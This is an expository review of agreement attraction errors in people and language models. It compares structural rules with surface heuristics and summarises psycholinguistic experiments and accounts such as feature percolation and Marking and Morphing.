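# Agreement attraction errors as a test of structural rules and surface heuristics in language models

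## Why agreement errors could reveal how a model chooses verbs

In English, the form of a present-tense verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Linguists call this number agreement. The verb agrees with the main noun of the subject, which is "key" in "the key to the cabinets is rusty". "Cabinets" is part of a phrase that describes the key, so it does not affect the verb.

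People sometimes produce "the key to the cabinets are rusty", even though the subject, "key", is singular. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand sentences, call this mistake agreement attraction and have studied it in experiments since Bock and Miller's first ones in 1991. An attractor is a noun that is not the verb's subject and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinets" does here. In "the key to the cabinet", the second noun is only a distractor, because it has the same number as the subject and so favors the correct verb. Experimenters usually give participants a preamble, the part of a sentence before the verb, and see which verb comes next.

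A language model predicts the next word of a text, so a researcher can give it a preamble such as "the key to the cabinets" and check whether it gives a higher probability to "is" or "are". Researchers care about the occasional wrong verb mainly as evidence of how the model arrives at the right verb the rest of the time.

### Two procedures that usually agree

A model can choose the right verb form by following a structural rule, which means finding the verb's subject by its grammatical position and copying its number, whatever other nouns occur. It can also use a surface heuristic based on word order, distance, frequency or neighbouring words, which gives the right form only when these cues happen to indicate the subject's number. The simplest such heuristic is to copy the number of the nearest noun before the verb.

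| Preamble | Structural rule | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |

The two procedures give different answers only in the last two rows, and ordinary text contains few sentences like those. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) counted attractors in a test set of 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences for *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They found that 94.7% of the sentences had none and 4.3% had exactly one. Only 561 sentences, about one in two thousand, had four. A program that always copied the nearest noun's number would therefore score around 95% on this set without identifying the subject. For this reason, Linzen and Baroni (2020) warn in their survey, *Syntactic Structure from Deep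 Learning*, that overall accuracy is little evidence of whether a network can identify the subject.

Some French past participles agree with an object that comes earlier in the sentence, as "acceptées" agrees with "offres" in the French for "the offers that the directors have accepted". Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, found that copying the number of the last noun before the participle gave the right answer 88.6% of the time. This heuristic beat one of the two kinds of neural language model they trained, which scored 80.8%, and came close to the other, which scored 93.5%.

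Average accuracy can also hide a fixed preference for one verb form. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked models through training and found an early stage when the models preferred "is" to "are" after almost every preamble. If half the test subjects are singular and half are plural, this preference scores about 50%, so the models would appear to be guessing if we looked only at the average. Michaelov and Arnett also say that relying on a few preceding words might be enough to produce most of the grammatical text that models write, because related words tend to be close together in natural language. If so, the heuristic would partly explain why models write grammatically.

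### From errors to mechanisms

Errors can help distinguish two mechanisms that succeed on the same sentences. For example, one model might apply the structural rule but have learned the wrong grammatical number for some rare nouns, while another matches the verb to the nearest noun. Both might score 95%. The first model's errors would be scattered over all four rows of the table above, wherever one of those rare nouns is the subject, while the second model's errors would all fall in the last two rows.

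The general form of this argument comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and neural networks recognise objects by the same strategy, and they argued that accuracy cannot settle it. Their measure starts from how often two deciders would both be right or both be wrong by pure chance. If the two have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, that share is

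$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Two models that are each right on 95% of sentences, with unrelated errors, would still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this expected overlap, $c_{exp}$, by measuring how far the observed overlap, $c_{obs}$, exceeds it, as a fraction of the largest possible excess: $\kappa = (c_{obs} - c_{exp})/(1 - c_{exp})$. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same items. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to images, the networks were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with people than expected by chance.

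Systematically different errors are good evidence against a shared strategy, but similar errors do not establish one. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. Likewise, testing which verbs a model produces can rule out candidate mechanisms, but it cannot distinguish between two that give the same verb for every preamble tested.

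*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that an image classifier can be right in only one way but wrong in many. If it labels a cat as a truck, the choice of "truck" reveals something about the classifier. A model choosing between "is" and "are" has only one wrong option, so all the information lies in which preambles draw the wrong verb and how often. Researchers on agreement therefore build sets of sentences that differ in a controlled way, like the four above, and compare error rates across conditions. The resulting pattern is the error profile.

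A serious objection is that people make these errors too. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, note that the constraint is easy to state but speakers sometimes fail to apply it. Linguists generally still credit speakers with the structural rule and look for the cause of the errors in how speakers apply it. According to von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, the best current explanations are based on how people store and retrieve linguistic information in working memory. A speaker may have analysed the sentence correctly and still retrieve the grammatical number of "cabinets" when saying the verb.

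So an error like "the key to the cabinets are" does not prove that a model uses a heuristic. The model may have found the subject but lost track of its number. Linzen and Leonard drew this conclusion about neural networks in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), arguing that because people also make errors, only the detailed pattern can show whether the two are alike. The error rate alone still gives some information. A program that strictly copied the nearest noun's number would get every "key to the cabinets" wrong, whereas people get most of them right. A model that errs on a tenth of such preambles is therefore not strictly copying. It might be using a fallible version of the rule or a better heuristic, and distinguishing between those takes more conditions than the four in the table.

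### What a language model computes

Given the words so far, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the key to the cabinets", it might give "is" a probability of 0.06 and "are" 0.02, with the rest spread over "was", "that", "in" and thousands of other words. The usual test compares the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms, without asking the model for a grammatical judgement, and the model passes if the correct form is more probable.

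The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of connected simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. Words enter the network as lists of numbers (vectors). The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each example so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. If a model has anything like a rule of agreement, it learned it from text through these adjustments.

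Earlier studies of agreement mostly used recurrent networks, which read from left to right and keep a single vector, the hidden state, as their record of everything so far. After the network reads "cabinets", any information it still has about "key" must be in that vector. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with added gates that control how much of the record each new word overwrites, so it can retain information for longer.

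Nearly all leading models today are transformers, which keep a vector for every word instead of a single running record. Attention heads move information between these vectors. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to each earlier word and brings in information from those words in proportion to their weights. Each layer has several heads and a block of neurons. Pythia-1b, a small research model that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) analyze in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, has 16 layers with 8 heads in each.

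Yao and colleagues also describe the minimum that any agreement mechanism must do. It must register and store the number of "key", carry that number to the verb's position, and favour "is" over "are" there. "Cabinets" could interfere at more than one of these steps. The plural might reach the verb's position instead of the singular, or the singular might arrive along with a competing signal. Both failures can produce the same wrong verb, so the output alone can't distinguish them.

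### How the question reached neural networks

Jeffrey Elman showed in 1991 that a simple recurrent network could learn to predict verb number in a small artificial language, even across a relative clause. The modern line of work begins with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). Linzen and his colleagues cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences before a present-tense verb and trained an LSTM with only 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network was a classifier trained with explicit feedback on verb number, not yet a language model. They used 9% of the shortened sentences for training and kept 90% for testing, so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure.

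The full network was wrong in 0.83% of cases. Linzen and colleagues ran a control showing that a network can get most verbs right without being able to identify the subject. They trained a second network on the nouns alone, in their original order, with every verb, preposition and "that" removed. A list such as "key, cabinets" doesn't show which noun is the subject, yet this network still got about 95% right on ordinary text, only about four percentage points below the full network. The gap was much larger on the rare preambles where the last noun before the verb was an attractor. There the nouns-only network erred on 40% to 46%, depending on which kinds of noun it received, and the full network on about 6%. With four attractors, their error rates were 84% and 17.6% respectively.

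With no noun between subject and verb, the full network was about as accurate when they were fifteen words apart as when they were close. Attractors made errors more likely, especially in some constructions. When a single attractor stood inside a relative clause that opened with a word such as "that", the error rate was 9.9%. When the clause lacked that word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are", the rate was 25%. English readers find the clause boundary either way, but the network evidently relied on the opening word to find it. Comparing error rates across constructions can reveal this kind of fact about a mechanism, which a score of 99% would hide.

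Some of the model's mistakes had nothing to do with finding the subject. It chose a singular verb after "Japanese aircraft", where the writer meant several planes, because "aircraft" has the same form in the singular and plural. In "the ship that the player drives has a very high speed", it predicted a plural verb although the sentence contains no plural noun. Linzen and colleagues suspected that it had mistaken "drives" for a plural noun. Researchers who count wrong verbs as evidence of attraction need to exclude cases like these first.

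The result that got the most attention at the time was negative. Linzen and colleagues also trained a language model of the same size, which learned only to predict the next word and got no special feedback on verbs. It erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A network that had merely lost track of the subject would have performed at about chance, so this one was matching verbs to the attractors. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), still erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks needed more direct instruction.

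Kuncoro and colleagues overturned that conclusion about two years later by training the same type of LSTM language model with 350 hidden units instead of 50 and tuning it more carefully. Jia (2019), in a review also titled *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, compares the two models' error rates, which fell from 33% to 3.0% with one attractor and from 70% to 13.8% with four. Size alone did not explain the improvement, given the Google model's results. The training text also mattered, since a model trained mostly on news made errors 20% of the time with four attractors.

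But Kuncoro and colleagues noticed that a first-noun heuristic could also explain their good results. In about 80% of the test sentences with several attractors, the subject was the first noun. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would do very well on these sentences, and would also give the correct verb in all four rows of the table above. When they changed the sentences so that the first noun was no longer a reliable guide, the language model made more errors. Testing with attractors can therefore detect reliance on the nearest noun but miss reliance on the first.

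Even small transformers now learn agreement early in training. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b had learned it within the first 2% of its training. They used sentences with phrases like "the key to the cabinet" and counted a singular-plural pair as correct only if the model got both right. The model scored 99.0% at that early point and 94.8% at the end, a somewhat puzzling drop. All the errors at the end were in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject.

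## The human pattern: when people make agreement errors

To tell whether a model errs like a person, researchers need to know which sentences lead people to make agreement errors and how reliable each finding is. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In production experiments, people finish a preamble aloud and the experimenter counts the agreement errors. In comprehension experiments, people read sentences with a correct or incorrect verb, and the experimenter times their reading or asks whether the sentence is acceptable.

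### Finishing a sentence aloud

In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played recorded preambles to 40 students, who repeated each one as fast as they could and completed the sentence however they liked. Every preamble contained the subject and a second noun, each either singular or plural. Bock and Miller collected 320 responses to each of the four combinations and counted the verbs that didn't agree with the subject.

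| Type of preamble | Wrong verbs in 320 responses |
|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 2 |
| The key to the cabinets | 50 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 4 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 7 |

The attraction effect is the rise in errors when the second noun differs from the subject in number. Errors rose from 2 to 50 after singular subjects, but only from 4 to 7 after plural subjects. Researchers call this difference the number asymmetry. It is evidence against the idea that speakers simply mistake the nearest noun for the subject, because that mistake would produce about as many errors with "the keys to the cabinet" as with "the key to the cabinets". Bock and Miller concluded that most of the speakers who made errors had probably identified the subject correctly.

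They also considered whether the students had misheard "the label on the bottles" as "the label and the bottles", which takes a plural verb. But the same mishearing should have led to plural verbs after "the label on the bottle" too, and there were almost none.

The asymmetry also appears outside the laboratory. Bock and Miller found that 82% of 83 attraction errors in collections from speech and print involved a plural attractor. In an older sample from the exam papers of English students, 38 out of 46 did. Slioussar and Malko (2016) report in *Gender Agreement Attraction in Russian* that the same asymmetry has appeared in every language in which psycholinguists have studied number attraction.

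With number, attractors in the less common form, the plural, cause more errors. This asymmetry does not carry over to grammatical gender. Slioussar and Malko's review covers experiments in which speakers had to match an adjective or verb to a masculine or feminine subject. Attractors of either gender caused errors, but in French and Spanish, masculine attractors after feminine subjects caused more, even though masculine is the more common gender and the default. A model tested on French gender should therefore not have to show the number asymmetry to count as human-like.

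The counts in the table do not translate directly into an error rate. Many responses could not have been wrong in number, because the speaker garbled the preamble or chose a verb such as "fell", which has the same form after singular and plural subjects. When the two nouns differed in number, 17% of the verbs that showed number were wrong. Rates also vary with the materials. In Bock and Miller's second experiment, 64 new speakers completed preambles like "the author of the speeches" and made 29 errors in 512 responses, or about 6%. The rate for preambles like "the key to the cabinets", also counted over all responses, was 16%. A model's overall error rate is therefore a weak basis for comparison with people.

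Bock and Miller found that agreement errors did not increase when more words separated the subject from the verb. They lengthened half of their preambles, as in "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets", and singular subjects with plural attractors drew 25 errors in the short versions and 25 in the long. The longer preambles were harder to remember. Students made nearly three times as many mistakes in repeating them, and those with low scores on a test of working memory made more such mistakes (a correlation of −0.46). The same scores had almost no relation to agreement errors (0.05). If a model's record of the subject faded a little with every word, the model, unlike the students, would make more agreement errors on the long preambles.

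### Which nouns attract

Bock and Miller compared agreement errors after prepositional phrases, as in "the key to the cabinets", and after relative clauses, which have a verb of their own, as in "the boy that liked the snakes". When the two nouns differed in number, 72% of the errors followed prepositional phrases. This suggests that errors depend on the kind of phrase as well as on the last noun before the verb. But the two sets used different nouns, so the nouns themselves could have caused the difference.

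Bock and Cutting removed that problem in 1992. As Arehalli and Linzen describe the experiment, speakers completed matched preambles such as these:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers

"Singers" comes last in both and is equally far from "tape", so the nearest-noun heuristic predicts no difference. Attraction was still stronger from the prepositional phrase. Errors stayed below 15% even in the worst condition, so this is a difference between two small effects, but a second group also found it. *Are feature assignment errors due to attraction?* (Khristov, Stateva and colleagues, 2025) lists that group as Solomon and Pearlmutter.

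A sharper test puts two possible attractors in one preamble. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", "of the company" describes the presidents, and the whole of "to the presidents of the company" describes the threat. "Company" is nearer to the verb in word order, but "presidents" is nearer in the structure of the sentence, because it lies one level below the subject and "company" lies two. Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol (2002), in *Subject-verb agreement errors in French and English*, ran the experiment in both languages in parallel and found more errors when the plural noun was the middle one, as in "the threat to the presidents of the company are serious", than when it was the last one, as in "the threat to the president of the companies are serious". Arehalli and Linzen put the human error rates at between about 1.3% and 9.6%, depending on the condition.

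This result rules out the nearest noun as the main cause of the errors. It is less decisive about the role of structure, because the middle noun is also closer to the subject in plain word order. A mechanism that gave more weight to early nouns than to late ones, without representing what modifies what, would produce the same ranking. A language model might work this way, since a first-noun heuristic could explain many of the correct answers in Kuncoro and colleagues' test set.

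Another experiment, by Vigliocco and Nicol in 1998, separated word order from structure by turning statements into questions. In "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?" the noun closest to the verb is the subject, "helicopter", rather than "flights". Khristov and colleagues report that speakers still made about as many errors in such questions as in statements like "The helicopter for the flights are safe".

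French allows an even closer comparison. *Jean parle aux patientes que le médicament guérit* means "Jean speaks to the patients whom the medicine cures". Replacing *parle* ("speaks") with *dit* ("tells") gives "Jean tells the patients that the medicine cures". The nouns and their order stay the same, but the patients are the object of "cures" only in the first sentence. *Task-dependency and structure-dependency in number interference effects in sentence comprehension* (Franck, Colonna and Rizzi, 2015) reviews production experiments in which speakers wrongly made "cures" plural in sentences of the first kind but not the second. A heuristic based only on the order and number of the nouns could not tell these sentences apart. This is stronger evidence for structure than the stacked phrases, though a model could in principle use the change of verb to distinguish them.

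In "speaks to the patients whom the medicine cures", the attractor comes before the subject. Bock and Miller had already tested this order in English in a third experiment, where 64 students completed preambles like "the composers that the song". The next verb should agree with "song", the nearest noun, rather than with "composers", the first. Of the verbs that showed number, 93% agreed with the nearer noun. Speakers switched which noun they followed when the grammar required it, and neither "copy the first noun" nor "use a plural verb if any noun is plural" explains this.

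The 37 errors in this experiment were rather different. In 25 of them, the first noun was plural and named people or other living things. "The politicians that the flag" is awkward to complete because flags rarely act on politicians, and some speakers reversed the relation. One continued "the politician that the flags" with "were waving", as if the politician were waving the flags. Among completions that showed which noun the speaker had treated as the subject, Bock and Miller found agreement errors in 38% of those with the relation reversed and 14% of the rest. So people sometimes make agreement errors because they have the wrong subject in mind, which makes a wrong verb in a sentence like this weaker evidence that they lost track of a number.

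Word order seems to matter most where English has no clear agreement rule. Haskell and MacDonald (2005) asked people to complete questions such as "Can you ask Brenda if the boy or the girls", and compared the results with those for "the boys or the girl". English has no settled rule for a subject that joins a singular and a plural noun with "or", so neither a singular nor a plural verb counts as an error. People chose a plural verb more often when the plural noun came second, next to the verb. In Arehalli and Linzen's comparison, this effect was large in people and much smaller in every model they tested.

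The usual reading is that both nouns are equally close to the verb in structure, so only word order can explain the result. Some linguists place the second noun deeper in the structure, which would make its influence even harder to explain by structure. Keung and Staub offered another account of the result in 2018. Even on the usual reading, the experiment doesn't show that people follow word order in "the key to the cabinets", where a rule does apply.

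### Whether meaning matters

A singular phrase can bring several objects to mind. "The label on the bottles" normally means many labels, one for each bottle, while "the key to the cabinets" can mean a single key. If speakers chose verbs by the number of things they had in mind, they should produce more plural verbs after the label phrase. Bock and Miller tested both types and counted 19 errors for phrases like "the label on the bottles" and 18 for phrases like "the key to the cabinets." A separate group of raters confirmed that the two types differed in how many objects they suggested.

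Humphreys and Bock (2005) got a different result with collective nouns, which are singular in form but refer to groups. Their participants completed preambles such as "the gang on the motorcycles" and "the gang near the motorcycles". These have the same nouns in the same order, but the first suggests gang members each on their own motorcycle, while the second suggests one group standing beside some motorcycles. Arehalli and Linzen report that people used plural verbs more often after the preambles with "on", and cite earlier experiments that also found that plural meanings increase plural agreement.

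The two results are compatible if meaning affects agreement with a subject such as "gang" but has little effect with a subject such as "label". However, they make a poor general test of whether a model is human-like. A model that ignored the difference between "on" and "near" would match people's behavior with "label" but not with "gang". That mismatch might arise because the model doesn't know how gangs sit on motorcycles, which would be little evidence about how it finds the subject of a verb.

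Whether a noun referred to something alive had no such influence in Bock and Miller's second experiment. They swapped the nouns in pairs like "the author of the speeches" and "the speech of the authors". Plural attractors caused 13 errors when they named things and 16 when they named people or animals, and a repetition with 64 more students produced 13 and 12. We might expect nouns for living things to cause more errors, since they are more often the subjects of sentences. A model that had learned only what a typical subject looks like would presumably show that bias.

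### What readers notice

Readers do not choose the verb, so the experimenter can give them one that does not agree with its subject. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and a difficult word delays the next press. An incorrect verb slows readers down, but an attractor that agrees with the verb may hide the error, and readers then slow down less.

The best-known demonstration comes from Wagers, Lau and Phillips, in *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (2009). Their third experiment used sentences such as "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy". "Praise" should be "praises", because its subject is "reviewer". As Arehalli and Linzen recount, people read the wrong verb faster when the sentence began with "the musicians" than when it began with "the musician". "Musicians" is outside the relative clause and comes before the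 subject, so an attractor doesn't have to come between the subject and the verb or be part of the subject's phrase.

When the verb was the correct "praises", it made no difference whether the attractor was "musician" or "musicians". Attractors made ungrammatical sentences easier to read without making grammatical ones harder, a pattern called the grammaticality asymmetry. Wagers and colleagues found the same asymmetry with prepositional phrases, as long as another word separated the attractor from the verb, as in "the slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed to get attention".

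Wagers and colleagues put "unsurprisingly" between the plural noun and the verb because earlier studies had concluded that attraction also occurs in grammatical sentences. In 1999, Pearlmutter and colleagues found that people read "is" more slowly after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet", as if they took the correct verb for an error. Wagers and colleagues noticed that plural nouns take longer to read than singular ones anyway, and that some of this delay could spill over onto the next word. With "unsurprisingly" in between, the slowdown at the verb disappeared. Spillover can't explain attraction with wrong verbs, because there the attractor speeds up reading, and a delay from the plural could only work against that effect.

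Recordings of the brain's electrical activity mostly support the asymmetry. About 600 milliseconds after a grammatical error, the voltage over the back of the head typically rises. *On the Nature of Clitics and Their Sensitivity to Number Attraction Effects* (Santesteban, Zawiszewski and colleagues, 2017) identifies four studies that compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. In all four, attractors weakened the response to wrong verbs but did not change the response to correct ones. One of the studies found the same pattern both with and without an adverb before the verb, so spillover cannot be the whole explanation.

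### The dispute over grammatical sentences

Hammerly, Staub and Dillon reviewed the evidence for this asymmetry in 2019, and *The Reading Signatures of Agreement Attraction* (Lago, Acuña Fariña and Meseguer, 2021) reports their counts. Of the studies that measured attraction in both kinds of sentence, 91% found a significant effect in ungrammatical sentences and 38% in grammatical ones. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the two effects differ, which requires comparing them directly. Only 60% of the 45 studies that made this comparison found a significant difference.

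Hammerly and his co-authors also proposed that the asymmetry comes from response bias, a general inclination to treat sentences as grammatical. Suppose an attractor makes readers less certain about the subject's number in every sentence. In "the key to the cabinets are", the uncertainty and the bias both push readers towards accepting the sentence, so the attractor has a visible effect. In "the key to the cabinets is", the uncertainty pushes readers towards rejecting the sentence, but the bias counteracts it, so they could be just as confused without showing it. On this view, the asymmetry reflects how people make decisions more than how they process agreement, and a language model, which makes no such decision, would not be expected to reproduce it.

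Lago and colleagues tried to settle the matter with 160 Spanish readers and an eye-tracker, which is less open to concerns about response bias than a judgement task. Their sentences had the form "the notes that the girl wrote in the class cheered up her friend", with the Spanish verb for "wrote" either singular, as it should be, or plural. The attractor, "notes", came well before the verb, so spillover from the plural was unlikely. They gave each estimate with a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if their statistical model is right. For the total time that readers spent on the verb and the words just after it, they found:

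| Comparison | Change in reading time | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb instead of right verb | +56 ms | +43 to +69 |
| Plural first noun, wrong verb | −15 ms | −25 to −6 |
| Plural first noun, right verb | −5 ms | −14 to +4 |
| Difference between the two attraction effects | −10 ms | −23 to +4 |

Attraction clearly occurs in ungrammatical sentences, but it reduces the effect of the wrong verb by only about a quarter. In grammatical sentences, attraction is close to zero and could be in either direction. The estimate of the asymmetry, in the last row, has the expected sign, but its interval includes zero, so a study with 160 readers and 48 sets of sentences could not confirm it.

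If there is an effect in grammatical sentences, its direction is also uncertain. Lago and colleagues note that larger studies tend to find that an attractor makes a correct verb slightly easier to read, the opposite of what Pearlmutter and colleagues found. The speedup was 9 milliseconds in one experiment with 184 German readers and 13 milliseconds in a meta-analysis of many studies. Lago and colleagues attribute the older slowdowns to spillover from the plural, which seems right for ordinary reading.

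Spillover does not explain every slowdown, however. Nicol, Forster and Veres, in *Subject-verb agreement processes in comprehension*, ran five experiments on whether plural nouns interfere with reading as they do with speech. In some, readers chose at each step between the real next word and one that could not fit, such as "was" and "ink". In others, they decided whether the words were in a legitimate order. Franck, Colonna and Rizzi note that plural attractors slowed readers in these tasks even though the sentences were grammatical, and that spillover is an unlikely cause.

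Franck, Colonna and Rizzi used the French material described above in two different tasks. A plural attractor sped up reading when 72 students read grammatical sentences at their own pace without judging them. It slowed down other participants, who had to decide quickly whether sentences were acceptable. According to Santesteban and colleagues, judgements slowed whether or not the sentence was grammatical. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the task, so anyone who compares a model with "the human effect" in grammatical sentences has to say which task produced it.

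Lago and colleagues also found that people spent 17 milliseconds less on "the girl", including any rereading of earlier words, when the preceding noun was "notes" than when it was "note". Agreement could not be the cause, because readers had not yet reached the verb. Two nouns with the same number may be harder to keep apart in memory. Lago and colleagues thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, part of the gain that researchers credit to agreement begins before readers reach the verb.

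These small effects are a reason for caution about a finding by Parker and An (2018), which depends on comparing two attraction effects. Their participants read sentences such as "The waitress who sat the girls unsurprisingly were unhappy about all the noise", or a version in which the waitress "sat near the girls". In the first version, "girls" is a core argument, a noun that the verb needs to make sense. In the second, it is an oblique argument, introduced by a preposition. Arehalli and Linzen report that attractors made the wrong verb less noticeable when they were oblique, and that the difference appeared one word after the verb, at "unhappy". Parker and An did not report the corresponding analysis for grammatical sentences. The finding may well be right, but Lago and colleagues could not clearly establish a similar difference with 160 readers, so it would be rash to fail a model on this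 finding alone.

### Which effects can serve as a test

Comparisons between models and people should rely mostly on the firm effects, because a model that lacks a contested effect may still match human behavior. In the table below, an effect is firm if several experiments support it, or if it is large and has no serious rival explanation. A task-dependent effect changes with what people are asked to do. The contested group also includes effects that change with the choice of nouns or that rest on little evidence.

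| Effect | Example | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors after singular subjects cause errors | "The key to the cabinets are" | Firm |
| Singular attractors after plural subjects cause few or none | "The keys to the cabinet is" | Firm for number, but not for gender |
| Prepositional phrases attract more than relative clauses | "The tape from the singers", "the tape that promoted the singers" | Firm in production |
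| The attractor need not stand between subject and verb | "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?" | Firm |
| The structurally nearer noun attracts more | "The threat to the presidents of the company" | Firm in French and English, but nearness to the subject in word order could also explain it |
| Attractors make wrong verbs easier to read | "The musicians who the reviewer praise" | Firm, but only about 15 ms in the large Spanish study |
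| Attractors affect correct verbs | "The key to the cabinets is" | Task-dependent: slower in quick judgements, slightly faster or unchanged in ordinary reading |
| Attraction is larger in ungrammatical sentences | "The musicians who the reviewer praise" or "praises" | Contested: 60% of direct comparisons found it, and response bias might explain it |
| The nearer noun decides when "or" joins two nouns | "The boy or the girls" | Large, but contested as evidence about word order |
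| Plural meaning increases plural verbs | "The gang on the motorcycles" | Contested: present for "gang", absent for "label on the bottles" |
| Oblique arguments attract more than core ones | "Sat near the girls", "sat the girls" | Contested: little evidence, and only for ungrammatical sentences |

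## What each candidate mechanism predicts

Many mechanisms would lead people or language models to choose the wrong verb more often after a plural attractor. To find out which one a model uses, researchers need to write down what each mechanism predicts for every type of sentence before they test the model, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Some candidates come from theories of human error, and others are surface heuristics that a network could learn from text.

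### Errors in storing the subject's number

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which small phrases are parts of larger ones. "The cabinets" is part of "to the cabinets", which is part of the subject phrase, "the key to the cabinets". The subject phrase should get its number from its main noun, "key". According to the feature percolation account, as Wagers and colleagues describe it, the plural of "cabinets" occasionally moves up the tree, one phrase at a time, to the subject phrase. The verb then agrees with a subject phrase that the speaker has wrongly stored as plural.

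Percolation predicts fewer errors when a plural feature has further to climb through the tree to reach the subject phrase. In "the threat to the presidents of the company", it climbs two steps, from "the presidents" to the phrase beginning with "to" and from there to the subject phrase. In "the threat to the president of the companies", it climbs four. If the feature had a 30% chance of climbing each step, it would reach the subject phrase 9% of the time in the first case and less than 1% in the second. The middle noun should therefore cause more attraction than the last one. A noun in a prepositional phrase should also cause more attraction than one in a relative clause, because a relative clause adds layers to the tree. Percolation also predicts the number asymmetry if speakers store a plural as a feature and a singular as the lack of one, since "cabinet" then has no feature that could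 climb.

The percolation account does not easily explain errors like "the musicians who the reviewer praise so highly". "Musicians" is higher in the tree than "reviewer", so its plural feature would have to move down, and in the standard account features only move up. Even if features could move both ways, the effect should be weak over so many steps. Wagers and colleagues found that readers showed an attraction effect about as large as the one caused by a plural noun in a prepositional phrase.

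Marking and Morphing is a more precise account of the same general kind. Eberhard, Cutting and Bock (2005), in *Making Syntax of Sense*, put the number of the subject phrase on a continuous scale from singular to plural. In the first stage, marking, the speaker gives the phrase a value for how many things it refers to. In the second, morphing, the grammatical number of each noun in the phrase adds to that value:

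$$S(r) = S(n) + \sum_j w_j\,S(m_j)$$

$S(r)$ is the resulting number of the whole subject phrase. $S(n)$ is the marking value, which is 0 for one thing and 1 for clearly more than one. $S(m_j)$ is the grammatical number of each noun, which is 0 for an ordinary singular and slightly more than 1 for an ordinary plural. The weight $w_j$ is smaller for nouns deeper in the phrase. A second equation turns the total into the probability of a plural verb, where $b$ is a constant bias:

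$$P(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(r)+b)}}$$

Eberhard and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the results of 17 earlier studies. The main noun received a weight of 18.31, the other noun 1.39, and the bias was −3.42, which favours singular verbs. In "the key to the cabinets", "key" contributes nothing and "cabinets" contributes 1.60, so the probability of a plural verb is 14%. The same values give these predictions for all four preambles:

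| Preamble | $S(r)$ | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0 | 3% |
| The key to the cabinets | 1.60 | 14% |
| The keys to the cabinet | about 22 | almost none |
| The keys to the cabinets | about 24 | almost none |

The number asymmetry appears because a singular attractor contributes nothing, while a plural main noun contributes so much that the verb is practically certain to be plural. This prediction is a little too strong, since speakers make errors on about 3% of preambles like "the keys to the cabinet", averaged over studies, according to Wagers and colleagues. The typical gap between the equation and the data was about 3 percentage points over the 17 types of subject phrase in the earlier studies. It was about 8 points when Eberhard and colleagues applied the same values to 11 conditions from newer experiments.

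Unlike percolation, Marking and Morphing allows meaning to affect the verb. If a phrase is singular in form but brings several things to mind, $S(n)$ rises to 0.48, or to twice that if there are two reasons to think of several things. For collective nouns, the equation predicts a plural verb just under 60% of the time after "the gang near the motorcycles" and nearly 70% after "the gang on the motorcycles". Humphreys and Bock found a difference in the same direction. But the equation also predicts more errors after "the label on the bottles" (21%) than after "the key to the cabinets" (14%), a difference that Bock and Miller did not find.

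### Why correct verbs are informative

In both of these accounts, people have already stored the wrong number for the subject before they reach the verb. Suppose that a reader accepts a verb with probability $A$ if it matches the stored number and $B$ if it does not. If an attractor makes the reader store the wrong number with probability $m$, acceptance of wrong verbs rises by $m(A-B)$, and acceptance of correct verbs falls by the same amount. "Cabinets" should therefore make readers see a nonexistent error in "the key to the cabinets is" as often as it makes them miss the real error in "the key to the cabinets are".

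Wagers and colleagues tested this with 16 people who had two seconds to judge each sentence. A plural attractor raised acceptance of wrong verbs from 25% to 55%. On this account, acceptance of correct verbs should have fallen by the same 30 points, from 93% to 63%, but it fell only to 91%.

Storage accounts predict attraction effects of equal size but opposite direction on correct and incorrect verbs, so a statistical difference between the two effects is not evidence against these accounts. The size of the effect on correct verbs is more useful, because it should be substantial if readers stored the wrong number.

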